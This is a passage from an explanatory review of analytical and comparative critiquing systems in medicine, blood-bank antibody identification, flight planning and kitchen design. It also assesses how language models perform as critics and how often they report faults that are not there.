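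A language model also doesn't need its designers to list the possible goals in advance. TraumAID's designers left out the goal of emptying the stomach because their planner never needed it. The medical writing used to train a language model probably covers several uses for a nasogastric tube, and the model could consider them all. This addresses the failure that Gertner found.

Errors may be harder to detect when a language model infers the person's purpose. TraumaTIQ left 148 actions unexplained, and its developers could look through them for gaps in the knowledge base. A language model asked why a physician ordered a tube will tend to give a plausible purpose even when the notes don't support one. A critic that relies on this answer might approve a bad order because someone could have had a good reason for it. Designers could require the model to cite the passage that states the purpose,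 and treat any purpose it can't support this way as a guess.

A language model can't recover what nobody wrote down. Given the 97 trauma cases, it too would have found nothing about allergies, and would have had to judge whether the team forgot to ask or the record was incomplete. Free text can mislead in other ways, for example when a physician copies forward an old note whose goal is out of date.

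Van Beek and colleagues' procedure is easier to apply with a language model, because designers no longer have to write out every possible plan. The model can critique the order under each plausible purpose and ask the physician only if the comments differ. To measure its accuracy, researchers could have physicians privately record the purpose of each order before seeing the comments, then count the mistaken criticisms caused by misreading the purpose. The test should include orders with unusual purposes, such as a beta blocker for migraine in a patient who also has high blood pressure, because a model that always guesses the most common purpose would do well on routine cases.

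## How does a critic judge a proposed plan?

Even if it is clear that a physician wants to empty a patient's stomach, a critic still has to judge whether a nasal tube is a good way to do it. Analytical critics check the plan against rules, while comparative critics compare it with a plan of their own. Human reviewers seem to do both. Irandoust describes a study by Sumner and colleagues in which designers sometimes checked a solution against written guidelines and sometimes compared it with another solution.

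### Checking a plan against rules

A typical analytical rule has the form "if the plan contains X and the patient has Y, raise Z". For example, if the plan contains a beta blocker and the patient has asthma, the critic warns that the drug can provoke an asthma attack. The rule doesn't need to identify a better drug.

HyperCritic kept its medical facts separate from its critiquing tasks, so it could apply one rule to any drug. According to Gertner, one of its checks ran whenever a practitioner started a patient on a new drug, and searched the patient's record for anything that made the drug unsafe. Its builders could add a new contraindication as a single fact, without rewriting the check.

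An analytical critic can work with partial knowledge. Suppose 100 combinations of drug and illness are dangerous, and the builders have entered 40 of them. The critic will miss the other 60, but its warnings about the 40 will be as good as they would be with a complete list, because none of them depends on the missing entries. A program that chooses the drug itself is less safe with the same 40 facts, because it may recommend one of the other 60 combinations.

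However, a rule can produce false alarms if it lacks a needed exception. In the ventilator case that Rennels and Miller describe, the patient has raised pressure inside the skull and a blood pH of 7.60, well above the normal range of about 7.35 to 7.45. The physician proposes to raise the breathing rate from 8 to 11 breaths a minute. Faster breathing removes carbon dioxide, which pushes the pH higher but also narrows the blood vessels in the brain. Physicians of the period often used fast ventilation to lower the pressure in the skull this way. Specialists could disagree about whether that was wise in this patient, but a rule based only on pH would flag the plan as a plain mistake.

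VQ-ATTENDING, the critic in that case, had some protection against this because it ranked the goals of treatment before it examined the settings. The patient's oxygen tension was 40 mm Hg, less than half the normal level, so the program made adequate oxygen the primary goal and made avoiding oxygen toxicity and high airway pressure secondary. Its critique stated that the first goal might be urgent enough to override the others. An unranked list of rules would have flagged both too little oxygen and too much without indicating which mattered more.

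A critic can also use rules to check the reasoning behind a plan. Irandoust, following Silverman, lists four tests of the knowledge a person has used, which ask whether it is clear, coherent, workable, and consistent with reality. An anesthetic plan that names a drug without a dose is unclear, and one that calls for intubating the patient awake after putting him to sleep is incoherent. A plan is unworkable if it requires equipment the hospital doesn't own, and it conflicts with reality if it assumes a normal blood volume when the chart records heavy bleeding. A program could catch all four faults without being able to choose an anesthetic.

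Silverman and Wenig apply a similar idea to the steps of a task. Their critic has a list of the facts and steps that a proper solution normally uses, which they call normative cues. It checks which ones the expert has neglected, much as the blood-bank critic checks the person's procedure. But Silverman and Wenig concede that experts often reason from experience and can skip some cues without getting a poor result. A skipped step therefore justifies a reminder but is fairly weak evidence that the plan is wrong.

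### Comparing a plan with the machine's own

Gertner gives an example of an experienced surgeon watching a resident treat a patient with a gunshot wound in the abdomen. The resident decides to do a CT scan to find the bleeding and then go straight to the operating room. The surgeon points out that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information faster, and that the resident should probably X-ray the chest too, in case the bullet traveled upward. He can make both comments because he knows how he would have treated the patient. A program that compares a proposed plan with its own can likewise find a missing step or one with a better substitute. It can also find extra steps and steps in a different order.

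ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy critic, compared the physician's plan with its own level by level. To do this, a component called a hierarchical plan analyzer broke the physician's plan into decisions and subdecisions.

The hierarchy reduces the number of comments. For example, the top decision in a protocol might be whether to treat the patient today, the next which drugs to give, and the lowest the dose of each drug. If the physician postpones treatment and the program would have given four drugs, an item-by-item comparison would find four missing drugs and four missing doses. A hierarchical comparison can report one disagreement, about the delay. If both plans give the same drugs today, the comparison moves down to the doses, where a 50% difference is worth mentioning but a 2% difference probably isn't.

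When a physician asked why ONCOCIN's conclusion differed from hers, the program displayed an English translation of the rule it had used. Gertner reports that it then added the facts supporting the rule to a list of further items she could ask about. For example, a physician who disagreed with a reduced dose might learn that the program had applied a rule about low white cell counts, and then ask about the count. If someone had entered the wrong count, these two questions would lead her to the error.

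Miller's work on several critics helps to explain why this suited chemotherapy. According to Gertner, Miller concluded that fields differ in how much medical knowledge a critic needs. Where a field has established protocols, the critic only has to recognize departures from them. Ventilator treatment had no standard protocol, so VQ-ATTENDING had to reason about goals. The most demanding problems require reasoning from basic principles, which makes it much harder to produce a reliable plan to compare with the physician's.

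Irandoust also counts less interference as an advantage of comparative critics, arguing that they wait until the user has a nearly finished solution, whereas analytical critics work alongside the user throughout the task. This seems to confuse how a critic judges with when it comments. TraumaTIQ compared plans but commented during treatment, and a spelling checker is analytical even when it runs on a finished letter.

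### How ATTENDING judged an anesthetic

Anesthetists had no protocol like the ones ONCOCIN used, so Miller's ATTENDING had to represent many reasonable plans. His longer paper on the system, *ATTENDING*, identifies three problems in doing this: exploring all possible approaches to a patient, assessing their relative risks and benefits, and producing a readable critique.

Miller solved the first problem with a set of networks based on a method that other researchers had used to analyze sentences. Each network consists of states joined by arrows, and each arrow represents an action, such as giving general anesthesia or using halothane. High-level networks contain broad choices, such as general or regional anesthesia, and lower-level networks contain the decisions within each choice. A route through the whole set is a complete plan. One route that Rennels and Miller illustrate begins with general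 anesthesia and thiopental to put the patient to sleep, followed by rapid intubation using the muscle relaxant succinylcholine, and then nitrous oxide, curare and enflurane to maintain anesthesia.

The networks save their builders a lot of work. Suppose there are three ways to induce anesthesia, four to intubate, two muscle relaxants for use during the operation and two inhaled anesthetics. These combine into 48 plans, but the network needs only 11 arrows. The builders can attach medical knowledge to the arrows instead of judging each plan separately. A fourth way to induce anesthesia would add 16 plans but only one arrow.

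This shortcut requires the decisions to be largely independent. Miller thought this was true in anesthesia, where, as Gertner reports, the choice of intubation method is unrelated to the choice of induction drug. ATTENDING could therefore look for a better induction drug without reconsidering the rest of the plan. This would not work in trauma care, where the best treatment for a stab wound may depend on the patient's other wounds.

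For the second problem, each arrow had a list of potential risks for different kinds of patients. ATTENDING identified the risks that applied to the patient and rated them roughly. It could then refine these ratings with what Miller called contextual preference rules, which took account of the circumstances. The program also rated alternative routes and kept those with similar or lower risks for discussion. Miller regarded identifying and discussing these trade-offs as central to the method. The ratings relied on rules of thumb, not measured probabilities of harm.

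When the patient has severe asthma and a possibly low blood volume, ATTENDING follows the thiopental arrow that the anesthetist chose and finds the two risks that apply to the patient, airway spasm and a fall in blood pressure. It then examines the other arrows in the induction network and selects ketamine as an alternative because ketamine helps with both problems.

The network also included the option of inducing anesthesia with an inhaled drug. The critique doesn't mention it, and Rennels and Miller don't explain why. One likely reason is that inhaled drugs such as halothane relax the airways but lower blood pressure, so they would address the asthma but not the other risk.

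In the last step, the system writes the critique. ATTENDING passed the anesthetist's choice, its risks and the alternative to a prose generator, which assembled the paragraph from stored words and sentence fragments. Miller's method, PROSENET, kept the organization of the argument separate from its wording, so the generator could place the risks of thiopental before the advantages of ketamine in every such critique while varying the phrases with the patient. The generator added no medical judgment, so a reader who disagreed with a sentence could in principle trace it back to a particular arrow and risk.

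Irandoust classifies ATTENDING as a comparative critic, but its critique in the asthma case is partly analytical. If the builders had left ketamine out of the network, the program could still have warned about the two risks of thiopental, but it could not have offered a better option. Combining the two is useful because the warning gives the anesthetist a reason to change her plan, and the alternative may give her a safer choice.

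### When a good plan looks like an error

The number of false alarms from a comparative critic depends on how many of the good plans its builders foresaw. Suppose there are four equally good ways to treat a patient, physicians choose each of them equally often, and the program contains only one. If it comments on every difference, it will criticize three-quarters of the sound plans. Irandoust adds that when its plan and the physician's differ fundamentally, the program can only report that its own solution achieves good results, and can't explain what is wrong with the physician's. Users may also learn to make their work resemble the program's to avoid comments.

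ATTENDING avoided some of this by including many plans. But the anesthetist selected her plan from menus, so she presumably could not enter a technique that the network lacked. The program would not mistake an unfamiliar technique for an error, but it could not review the technique either.

Builders can also set a threshold for how much worse than the best alternative a proposal must be before the critic comments. Suppose a program estimates a 2% risk of serious complications for its own plan and 5% for the anesthetist's. With a threshold of two percentage points, it will comment on her plan. But if she has performed her technique hundreds of times, her true risk may also be 2%. Raising the threshold to four points removes this false alarm, but the critic will then miss a plan that really does add three points of risk. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other,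 whereas better estimates reduce both.

An analytical critic usually fails in the opposite way, by raising no objection to a plan that breaks none of its rules but is much worse than the alternative. The resident's CT scan for the gunshot wound may be safe and correctly performed, so a critic that checks only for dangerous steps would not mention the faster X-ray. Gertner accepted that rules were enough for kitchen design, where most decisions are matters of preference, but not for trauma care.

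Some critics combined these procedures. Irandoust describes a diagnostic critic by Rhein-Desel and Puppe that compared the user's diagnosis with its own, and separately checked the user's against a minimum standard and a library of obvious mistakes. In principle, such a program can present the obvious mistakes firmly and its other comments more tentatively. Another critic, for planning the operations of San Francisco's water department, commented on the user's plan and offered its own as an alternative. When several approaches are valid, presenting a difference as another option is less misleading than presenting it as an error, though the user then has to work out which plan is better.

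### Language models as judges

A language model can follow either procedure. It works as an analytical critic when given a checklist of requirements, and as a comparative critic when told to write its own plan first and then examine the differences. If it is told only to find problems, it may do some of each, and the user can't easily tell which procedure it is using.

A language model generates its review a fragment of a word at a time, using patterns it learned in training. HyperCritic could warn about asthma only if its store of facts linked the drug to asthma and the patient's record contained the diagnosis. A language model can write the same warning without meeting either condition. It can therefore comment on plans its builders didn't anticipate, but it can also describe a nonexistent fault as confidently as a real one.

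A model may invent a fault because it misreads the plan, for example reporting that nobody has ordered a white cell count when the order is on the second page, or because it gets a medical fact wrong. The wording of the request can also lead to invented faults, since "what is wrong with this plan?" presupposes that something is. If nearly every example in training contained a fault, the model has had few examples of sound work to approve. Finally, a model that writes its own plan first can mistake an unfamiliar good plan for a bad one, as any critic that works by comparison can.

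OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early attempt to train a model specifically to criticize. McAleese, Pokorny, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them as a reviewer would. They then trained the model on people's ratings of its critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than the contractors, but it reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. The researchers could adjust how thorough the critiques were, but more thorough critiques tended to contain more invented problems, the same trade-off involved in setting a threshold.

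Later tests covered harder material, and their results differ widely. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published scientific papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched an error on the list. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon, Izzo and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Human experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83.2%.

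The newer model may be better, but much of the gap probably comes from how each team counted. Son and colleagues compared the reports with a list of known errors, so a real mistake that nobody had recorded would count as invented. Gertner had the same problem with TraumaTIQ's extra comments. Bianchi and colleagues had experts judge each report, which is a fairer test of whether the faults are real, but most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The 83.2% also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. The serious errors in the first test are closer to what a physician would want a critic to catch, and the model missed about four in five of them.

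Both measurements are of models that have since been replaced, so the rates may be out of date. They also come from finished papers, not from plans that someone was about to carry out. To test a critic of plans, researchers could collect sound and faulty plans, including some good but unusual ones, and have experts judge every comment without knowing its source. They could then measure how many planted faults the critic misses and, using the sound plans, how often it invents one.

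Son and colleagues also ran each model eight times, and it rarely found the same errors again. ATTENDING would have produced the same critique of the same plan every time. A designer using a language model could keep only the comments that recur across runs, but this would discard real faults that the model found once and keep invented ones that it repeats. Requiring the model to cite a passage for every criticism would catch some misreadings, but not a false medical claim about a correctly quoted passage.

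## What did the blood-bank experiments find?

By the early 1990s researchers had built many critics but tested few of them on working professionals. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, described their experiment at Ohio State University as one of the few to evaluate critiquing with practitioners doing a real task. The task was antibody identification, which blood banks do when a patient's blood may react against donated blood. It suited the experiment because each case has a right answer to score against, and because skilled people sometimes get it wrong.

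### Reading a panel

Red blood cells carry surface molecules called antigens, which differ from person to person. A, B and D (the "Rh factor") are familiar, but there are many others. Someone who lacks an antigen may form antibodies against it after meeting it in a transfusion or a pregnancy. If a later transfusion contains that antigen, the antibodies can destroy the donated cells, which is sometimes fatal. *Computers to aid blood typing*, a news article about the Ohio State project, reported that fewer than one in ten people have an unusual antibody. Laboratories can't tell in advance who those people are, so they must screen everyone due to receive blood, as Rhees teaches University of Utah students in *Introduction to Antibody Identification*.

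If the screening test reacts, a technologist has to find out which antibody is responsible. She mixes the patient's serum with a panel of red cells from perhaps ten donors, using a chart that shows which antigens each cell carries. If a cell doesn't react, the patient presumably has no antibody against any antigen on it, so the technologist can rule those antibodies out. She then looks for one of the remaining antibodies, or a combination of them, that would explain the reactions.

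In *Design concepts underlying the use of an expert system*, Smith, Heinz Obradovich and colleagues classify this as abduction, or reasoning from observations to the explanation that best accounts for them. They mention that it is complicated by masking, which occurs when a patient has two antibodies and the cells that would reveal the second are already reacting to the first. It is also complicated by noisy data, because a reaction can be faint or fail to appear when it should.

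The way people inherit antigens is a common cause of missing reactions. Everyone has two copies of the gene that produces the antigens S and s. A person with two copies of the s version has a double dose of s on each red cell. A heterozygous person, with one copy of each version, has both antigens but only about half as much of each. An antibody against s (anti-s) may react clearly with the double dose and weakly, or not at all, with the single one.

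Suppose a patient has anti-s, and the panel includes the three cells below. K is an unrelated antigen.

| Cell | S | s | K | Reaction with the patient's serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | none |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | clear |
| 3 | yes | no | no | none |

A technologist who treats all nonreacting cells alike will rule out anti-S and anti-s because cell 1 carries both S and s. That leaves only anti-K to explain cell 2's reaction, so she reports it. The blood bank then looks for donors without K, and about nine in ten of those donors carry s. Testing the patient's own cells for K probably won't expose the mistake, because most people lack K and so could have formed anti-K.

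A more careful technologist would rule out anti-S on cell 3, which has a double dose of S. She would leave anti-s open, because the only cell that counts against it has a single dose of s. She can then separate anti-s from anti-K by testing another cell that has a double dose of s and no K. If that cell reacts, anti-K can't be the explanation.

### What the critic could see

AIDA's users recorded their reasoning as they worked by marking the panel on the screen, whereas HyperCritic had to reconstruct a practitioner's reasoning from records and TraumaTIQ had to infer a physician's purposes from her orders. In a version of AIDA for students, described in *The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993), users could mark each antibody as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed, each in its own color.

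The markings were useful to the technologist whether or not a program was reading them. One student liked that they carried over from one test to the next, so she didn't have to write down which antibodies were still possible. ATTENDING's users, by contrast, had to enter a plan from menus purely so that the program could review it. The markings also gave the critic access to intermediate conclusions. In the example above, a program given only the answer "anti-K" would have found it consistent with all three cells, but one that tracked the markings could identify the error as soon as the technologist crossed out anti-s after looking at cell 1. The program had no access to conclusions that the technologist reached but didn't mark.

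AIDA made four kinds of check. One was for wrong or missing markings. When a student ruled out anti-s on a heterozygous cell, the teaching version displayed a message that such a cell might react weakly, or not at all, even with anti-s in the serum. It also flagged an error if a student ruled out anti-Fyª because enzyme-treated cells did not react. Enzymes destroy that antibody's reactions, so this result could not rule it out. A marking was missing if the technologist had not ruled out an antibody that the data allowed her to rule out.

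The system also checked for incomplete protocols. A technologist who has found a plausible antibody should still rule out the others and test whether the patient's own cells lack the matching antigen, because people don't normally form antibodies against their own cells. Skipping either step leaves the protocol incomplete, even if the answer is correct.

The remaining two checks applied to the answer. AIDA looked for answers that contradicted the data, such as an antibody that can't explain one of the reactions. Miller and colleagues give the example of using anti-K to explain strong reactions that appear only in the first, room-temperature stage of testing, which anti-K is unlikely to produce. AIDA also looked for answers that were improbable even before considering the data, such as anti-C alone in an Rh-negative patient. Such patients have usually been exposed to the C antigen on cells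 that also carry D, which is much more likely to provoke an antibody. An expert who worked with the group called these answers "unicorns" and advised students who arrived at one by normal methods to go back and look more closely.

These last two checks correspond to the two terms that Bayes' rule multiplies. Neither proves an error, since some patients do have rare antibodies. But checks on the answer can catch mistakes that don't show up in the markings.

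### The critic against partial automation

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a report from the 1990s that the journal put online only in 2020, describes the group's first comparison, a pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists. In one role, partial automation, the computer completed subtasks automatically when the technologist asked it to. In the other, technologists did the whole analysis themselves while the computer monitored and critiqued it. Partial automation led to 29 percent more errors than critiquing.

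The researchers were especially interested in cases beyond the program's competence. For example, a patient's antibody may be so weak that even cells with a double dose of the antigen don't react. A program that rules out antibodies by the standard method will then eliminate the correct one. A technologist who asked the program to do this step sees a panel with the right answer already crossed out. She is left to choose among the wrong ones, and nothing directs her back to the faint reactions that made the standard method unsafe.

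If she does the ruling out herself, she has to look at each reaction and may notice that all of them are faint. She might then decide not to rule out the antibody. The critic would probably raise a false alarm, since by its rules she has missed a marking, but she would have a specific reason to reject it. If she gave way, the critic could still cause an error of commission.

The 29 percent figure is ambiguous. Read literally, it is a proportion, so there were 129 errors with partial automation for every 100 with the critic. Researchers also sometimes write "percent" when they mean percentage points, in which case an error rate of 20% with the critic would correspond to 49% with partial automation, a far larger effect. The study was also small, and the researchers' description of it as a pilot seems right. If the technologists were split evenly, each group had 16 people, and a few people who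 happened to be less skilled could account for a good part of a 29 percent difference in proportion.

This pilot is nevertheless the only blood-bank study that bears on whether the machine should go first, and it does so only indirectly. The technologist decided when to ask for help, the computer did only part of the analysis, and she still had to name the antibody. Neither version of the program began by giving its own answer, as MYCIN would have done. Machine-first advice would probably cause at least as much trouble as partial automation when the machine is wrong, but the pilot didn't test this. It also can't show which design is better on cases the machine handles well, where ruling out antibodies automatically would remove a tedious step in which people make slips.

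### The critic against no aid

In the second study, one group of technologists solved four cases with AIDA, and a control group solved the same cases without any decision support. Guerlain and colleagues reported in 1995 that the AIDA group had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across the four cases combined (p < 0.000005). If the critic had made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance less than once in 200,000 such experiments.

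The group's longer account, published in *Human Factors* in 1999, breaks the result down by case. AIDA was competent on three of the four cases, and the technologists who used it misdiagnosed none of them. Its knowledge was inadequate for the fourth. Misdiagnosis fell there too, but some technologists still got the wrong answer. The 1995 paper describes the improvement on this case as a trend, meaning that it was not statistically significant.

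The fall on the fourth case is usually given as 31%, which, like the 29% in the pilot, could mean percentage points or a proportion of the control group's rate. Suppose that each group had 16 people and that half of the control group misdiagnosed the case. A fall of 31 percentage points would leave 19% of the AIDA group wrong, or three people instead of eight. An improvement at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers often call such a result a "trend", the word used for this one. A proportional fall would leave about 35% wrong, or five or six people instead of eight. Chance would produce that more than 20% of the time, and few researchers would call it a trend. Under these assumptions, percentage points are the more likely reading.

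With groups this small, the true error rate on the other three cases may also be above zero. If 16 technologists all get a case right, the true error rate could still be as high as 17% without making that result very surprising. The finding is therefore better described as a large reduction in errors than as their elimination, though the overall reduction is hard to explain by chance.

Hagglund had argued that a critic could be useful before its knowledge was complete, and the fourth case is the best evidence for this in the blood-bank work. Guerlain and colleagues contrasted this case with partly automated systems, whose users often fail to recover from the machine's faulty reasoning. They said the critic succeeded because the computer can check the person's reasoning for errors, and the person, having done the task, has a basis for judging the computer's reasoning.

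The second reason is the one that matters when the machine is wrong, and a lower error rate on one case doesn't establish it. Although AIDA was not fully competent on the fourth case, it could still catch a technologist who ruled out an antibody on a heterozygous cell or stopped before completing the protocol. These correct criticisms could have produced the whole improvement even if technologists accepted every wrong one. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would count how often the critic made a wrong comment on that case and how often the technologist rejected it.

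The second study also doesn't show whether a critic is better than an adviser, because no group used a program that simply named the antibody. Such a program might have eliminated errors on the first three cases too, but it might have done harm on the fourth.

### Test cases and daily work

The experiments measured performance on cases that the researchers had selected, and wrong answers may be much rarer in a laboratory's daily work. *Procedural errors in antibody identification* (2020), another older study that the same journal put online that year, followed 1,057 routine workups over a year. Reviewers found that technologists had failed to follow the protocol in 41 of them (3.88%) and had identified the wrong antibody in none.

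That laboratory made no misidentifications in 1,057 workups, so its true rate was probably below about three in a thousand, and a critic would have had very few wrong answers to prevent. It could have caught the missed steps, which matter because a step that makes no difference in an easy case may be decisive in a hard one. But if it had also wrongly criticized one in 20 of the sound workups, it would have produced about 51 false alarms, somewhat more than the number of real procedural errors. Other laboratories may have less experienced staff or harder cases, and a rare error can still kill someone. Even so, the size of the improvement in the experiment is a poor guide to how much a critic would improve a blood bank's ordinary work.

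Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and several of their colleagues both built AIDA and tested it. This probably did little to bias the scoring, because a patient's antibodies are a matter of fact, but it could have affected the choice of cases. Miller and colleagues say that the teaching version contained "garden-path" cases, on which practicing technologists had already arrived at implausible answers. Designing a critic around such errors is sensible, but testing it on cases built around the same errors rather favors it.

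AIDA's builders knew where its knowledge ran out, so they could make the fourth case one that it handled poorly. The technologists had no warning, so the test was realistic for them, but the builders already understood this kind of failure. McCarthy's worry about brittleness was mainly about cases that nobody had foreseen.

An independent replication would address most of these objections, but there doesn't seem to have been one. Another laboratory could collect new difficult workups from several blood banks, choosing them without regard to what the critic can do. It could then assign technologists to work alone, with the critic, with partial automation, or with a program that names the antibody at the start. The partial automation and the antibody-naming program would need to be competent, and preferably built by people who believe in those approaches.

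### Thirty pilots and a forecast

The same Ohio State laboratory ran an experiment that did include machine-first advice, though it had no critic. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to revise a route after takeoff because of bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs, and all 30 worked through the same four cases in the same order.

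In the first design, the pilot drew a route on a map, one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the route's fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes. The second kept the drawing tool and also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. Of the three designs, this one is closest to the automatic subtasks in the blood-bank pilot study. The third had all these tools and also displayed the computer's own suggested route as soon as the case began.

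The third case tested brittleness. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer's default suggestion was an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it rated a route that just missed both predicted storms as safe. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together. Layton and colleagues considered the route a poor choice. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who saw the suggestion at the start.

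Nine of the ten pilots in the last group worked out routes on both sides of the storms, more than in either of the other groups, so simple trust in the machine does not seem to explain the result. But exploring alternatives was not enough protection. Several of these pilots rejected the western route because the display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes late in the flight, then returned to the computer's suggestion without examining it in the same way. One of them told the researchers afterward that he would prefer the western route.

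Layton and colleagues found a more specific cause in the first case. The computer's route passed north of a storm. Pilots who drew their own routes had to zoom in and decide where to begin turning back toward the destination. There they could see how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm, and they often asked themselves what would happen if the forecast were wrong. Most pilots who received a route from the computer looked at it on the national map and judged it satisfactory. Only two of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the same route as the computer, compared with nine of ten in each of the other groups. Every route the pilots chose in this case was reasonable, but the difference in attention would probably matter when the computer's route is bad.

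Some pilots who worked alone also chose poor routes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south around a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three of the pilots in this group never looked at the winds. Only one of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes went south. In the third case, one pilot without suggestions flew all the way around the eastern side of the weather and used 24% more fuel than a sensible western route required. He chose one waypoint at a time and never compared the whole route with a western one. Layton and colleagues concluded that the principle of limiting automation to keep people involved is too simple.

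The central result, one pilot in ten against four in ten, rests on small numbers. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in the same direction, about 15% of the time. The order of the three groups and the pilots' recorded remarks make the result more credible than the counts alone would, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer might show the best route on each side of a storm and leave the pilot to choose. They also proposed an alert for routes that came too close to a developing problem. The alert would be an analytical critic, and it could also have helped the pilot who drew the eastern route unaided, which better suggestions could not have done. A rule setting a minimum distance from severe storms would have been enough to flag the route in the third case, whether the pilot or the computer had proposed it.

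## How have critics been built into design and programming tools?

A kitchen design has no single correct answer, unlike a blood-bank test for the antibodies in a patient's serum. Two good designers can draw different floor plans for the same family, and the family may change its mind about what it wants after seeing the first one. Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues (1993), in *Embedding critics in design environments*, argued that a program that produces the solution itself is poorly suited to such work. Nobody can write down all the knowledge that bears on a design, and that knowledge keeps changing. Clients can state only some of their requirements at the start and discover the rest by looking at proposals. The knowledge is also divided between people, since the designer may know about plumbing but only the family knows how it cooks.

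An expert system needs a full statement of the problem, and a change in that statement can invalidate its whole answer. A critic's rules are more independent of one another. If a family asks for a larger refrigerator halfway through a kitchen design, a rule about the distance between the stove and the window still applies.

The lack of a right answer also makes design critics hard to evaluate, so much of the evidence comes from watching designers at work.

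### What happens when the designer places a stove

Gerhard Fischer's group at the University of Colorado built several versions of a kitchen-design program. *Design critiquing systems* (Robbins, 1998) lists them as CRACK, JANUS, HYDRA and KID. The designer picks sinks, stoves and cabinets from a palette and arranges them on a floor plan. The group doubted that designers would browse a collection of design principles for its own sake, so JANUS linked one to the drawing tool. A problem in the drawing would then lead the designer to the relevant page.

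HYDRA kept the basic procedure of JANUS. Each object on the plan has its own rules, and when the designer makes a change, the program runs the rules of every object affected. For example, one rule requires a stove to be "away from" all windows, which the program defines as a gap of more than 12 inches. The rule applies only if the stove generates heat and the window has flammable curtains, so a microwave oven or a bare window would not trigger it. If these conditions hold and the designer places the stove under the window, the program displays the message "Stove-1 is not away from Window-1".

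This message doesn't explain why the distance matters. The builders attached the wording to the spatial relation so that many rules could share it. When the designer selects the message, the program opens a page of recorded arguments about where to put a stove. One argument for keeping it away from a door is that small children passing through could burn themselves. An argument against is that a stove near the dining-room door makes it easy to serve hot food. The designer can then ask to see an earlier kitchen design that follows the rule, or one that breaks it.

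Few critics give users reasons to reject the critic's advice. Such reasons are useful here because the rule against putting a stove by a door is only a generalization about kitchens. If a designer's clients have no children and eat in the next room, the program's records provide a good case for leaving the stove there.

### Requirements that switch rules on and off

JANUS often gave irrelevant advice because, according to Fischer and colleagues, its only goal was a "good" kitchen by common standards and it had no information about what a particular client wanted. HYDRA added a form based on the questionnaires that professional designers give their customers, with questions about the size of the family, how often they cook and whether the cook is left-handed. If the designer enters that the cook is left-handed, the program starts checking that the dishwasher is to the left of the sink.

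The program derives some of these rules from the recorded arguments. Each argument has a label, such as "safety" for the risk to children or "efficiency" for the convenience of serving food. When the designer marks safety as important, the program finds a safety argument for keeping the stove away from doors and switches on a rule that requires this. If the designer marks efficiency instead, the program finds an efficiency argument against keeping it away from doors and switches on the opposite rule. A designer who cares about both can give each a weight, and the program displays a number beside each message showing the weight of the requirement behind it.

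A designer can also select a perspective, which is a set of rules for one kind of concern. The standard rule puts the top cabinets 150 cm above the floor. Fischer and colleagues describe a perspective for an imaginary family, the Smiths, that sets the height at 80% of the cook's height, or 120 cm for a cook who is 150 cm tall. A perspective for resale value accepts anything from 140 to 160 cm. No height satisfies both rules for that cook, so the designer has to decide whether the kitchen is mainly for the Smiths or for whoever buys their house.

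When the designer states the goal, the program doesn't have to guess it, as TraumaTIQ did, but a designer can also get rid of a critical message by changing the stated goal. In the same imaginary project, a designer called Bob puts the dishwasher to the right of the sink, then moves it to the left when the program displays a message that the cook is left-handed. He then remembers that the Smiths plan to sell in two years, so he switches to the resale perspective, in which the rule favors the right side, and moves the dishwasher back. Bob has a good reason to switch, but the program would respond the same way to a designer who didn't.

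Designers can ignore any message, and they can change the rules. An extension called JANUS-MODIFIER let them edit the program's kitchen knowledge, and in HYDRA they could do this by filling in forms called property sheets. Fischer and colleagues claimed that changing one critic doesn't affect the others. This is true of the rules themselves, but several rules can share a relation such as "away from". If a designer raises its minimum distance from 12 inches to 24 because of a fire risk at the window, the rule about doors becomes stricter too, unless she defines a separate relation for windows.

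### What designers did with the criticism

Fischer and colleagues mention a 1989 study in which 24 rules were enough to help both amateur and expert kitchen designers. This supports Hagglund's claim that a critic can be useful with partial knowledge, but they give no measure of how much the rules helped.

The findings from FRAMER, the group's critic for people laying out the windows of a computer program, were less encouraging. Many users did not understand why a suggestion would help them or what would happen if they took it, and these users tended to follow the advice whether or not it suited their situation. They made these errors of commission even though they had already proposed a design of their own. Proposing first can give someone a basis for judging a criticism, but apparently only if they understand the criticism.

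FRAMER's developers responded with short explanations. The Colorado group later concluded that design questions often have no short answer, so it favored recorded arguments for and against the possible answers. This seems sensible but needs testing. An experimenter could give some designers only the critic's messages and others the messages with the arguments, include some bad advice, and count how often each group followed the bad advice.

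The timing of a critic's advice affected how easily users could act on it. When users had to ask for a review, they often waited until they thought the design was complete, and by then problems were hard to fix. In a later study with the same tool, a critic that commented unprompted detected problems earlier, although professional designers found that such comments could break their concentration.

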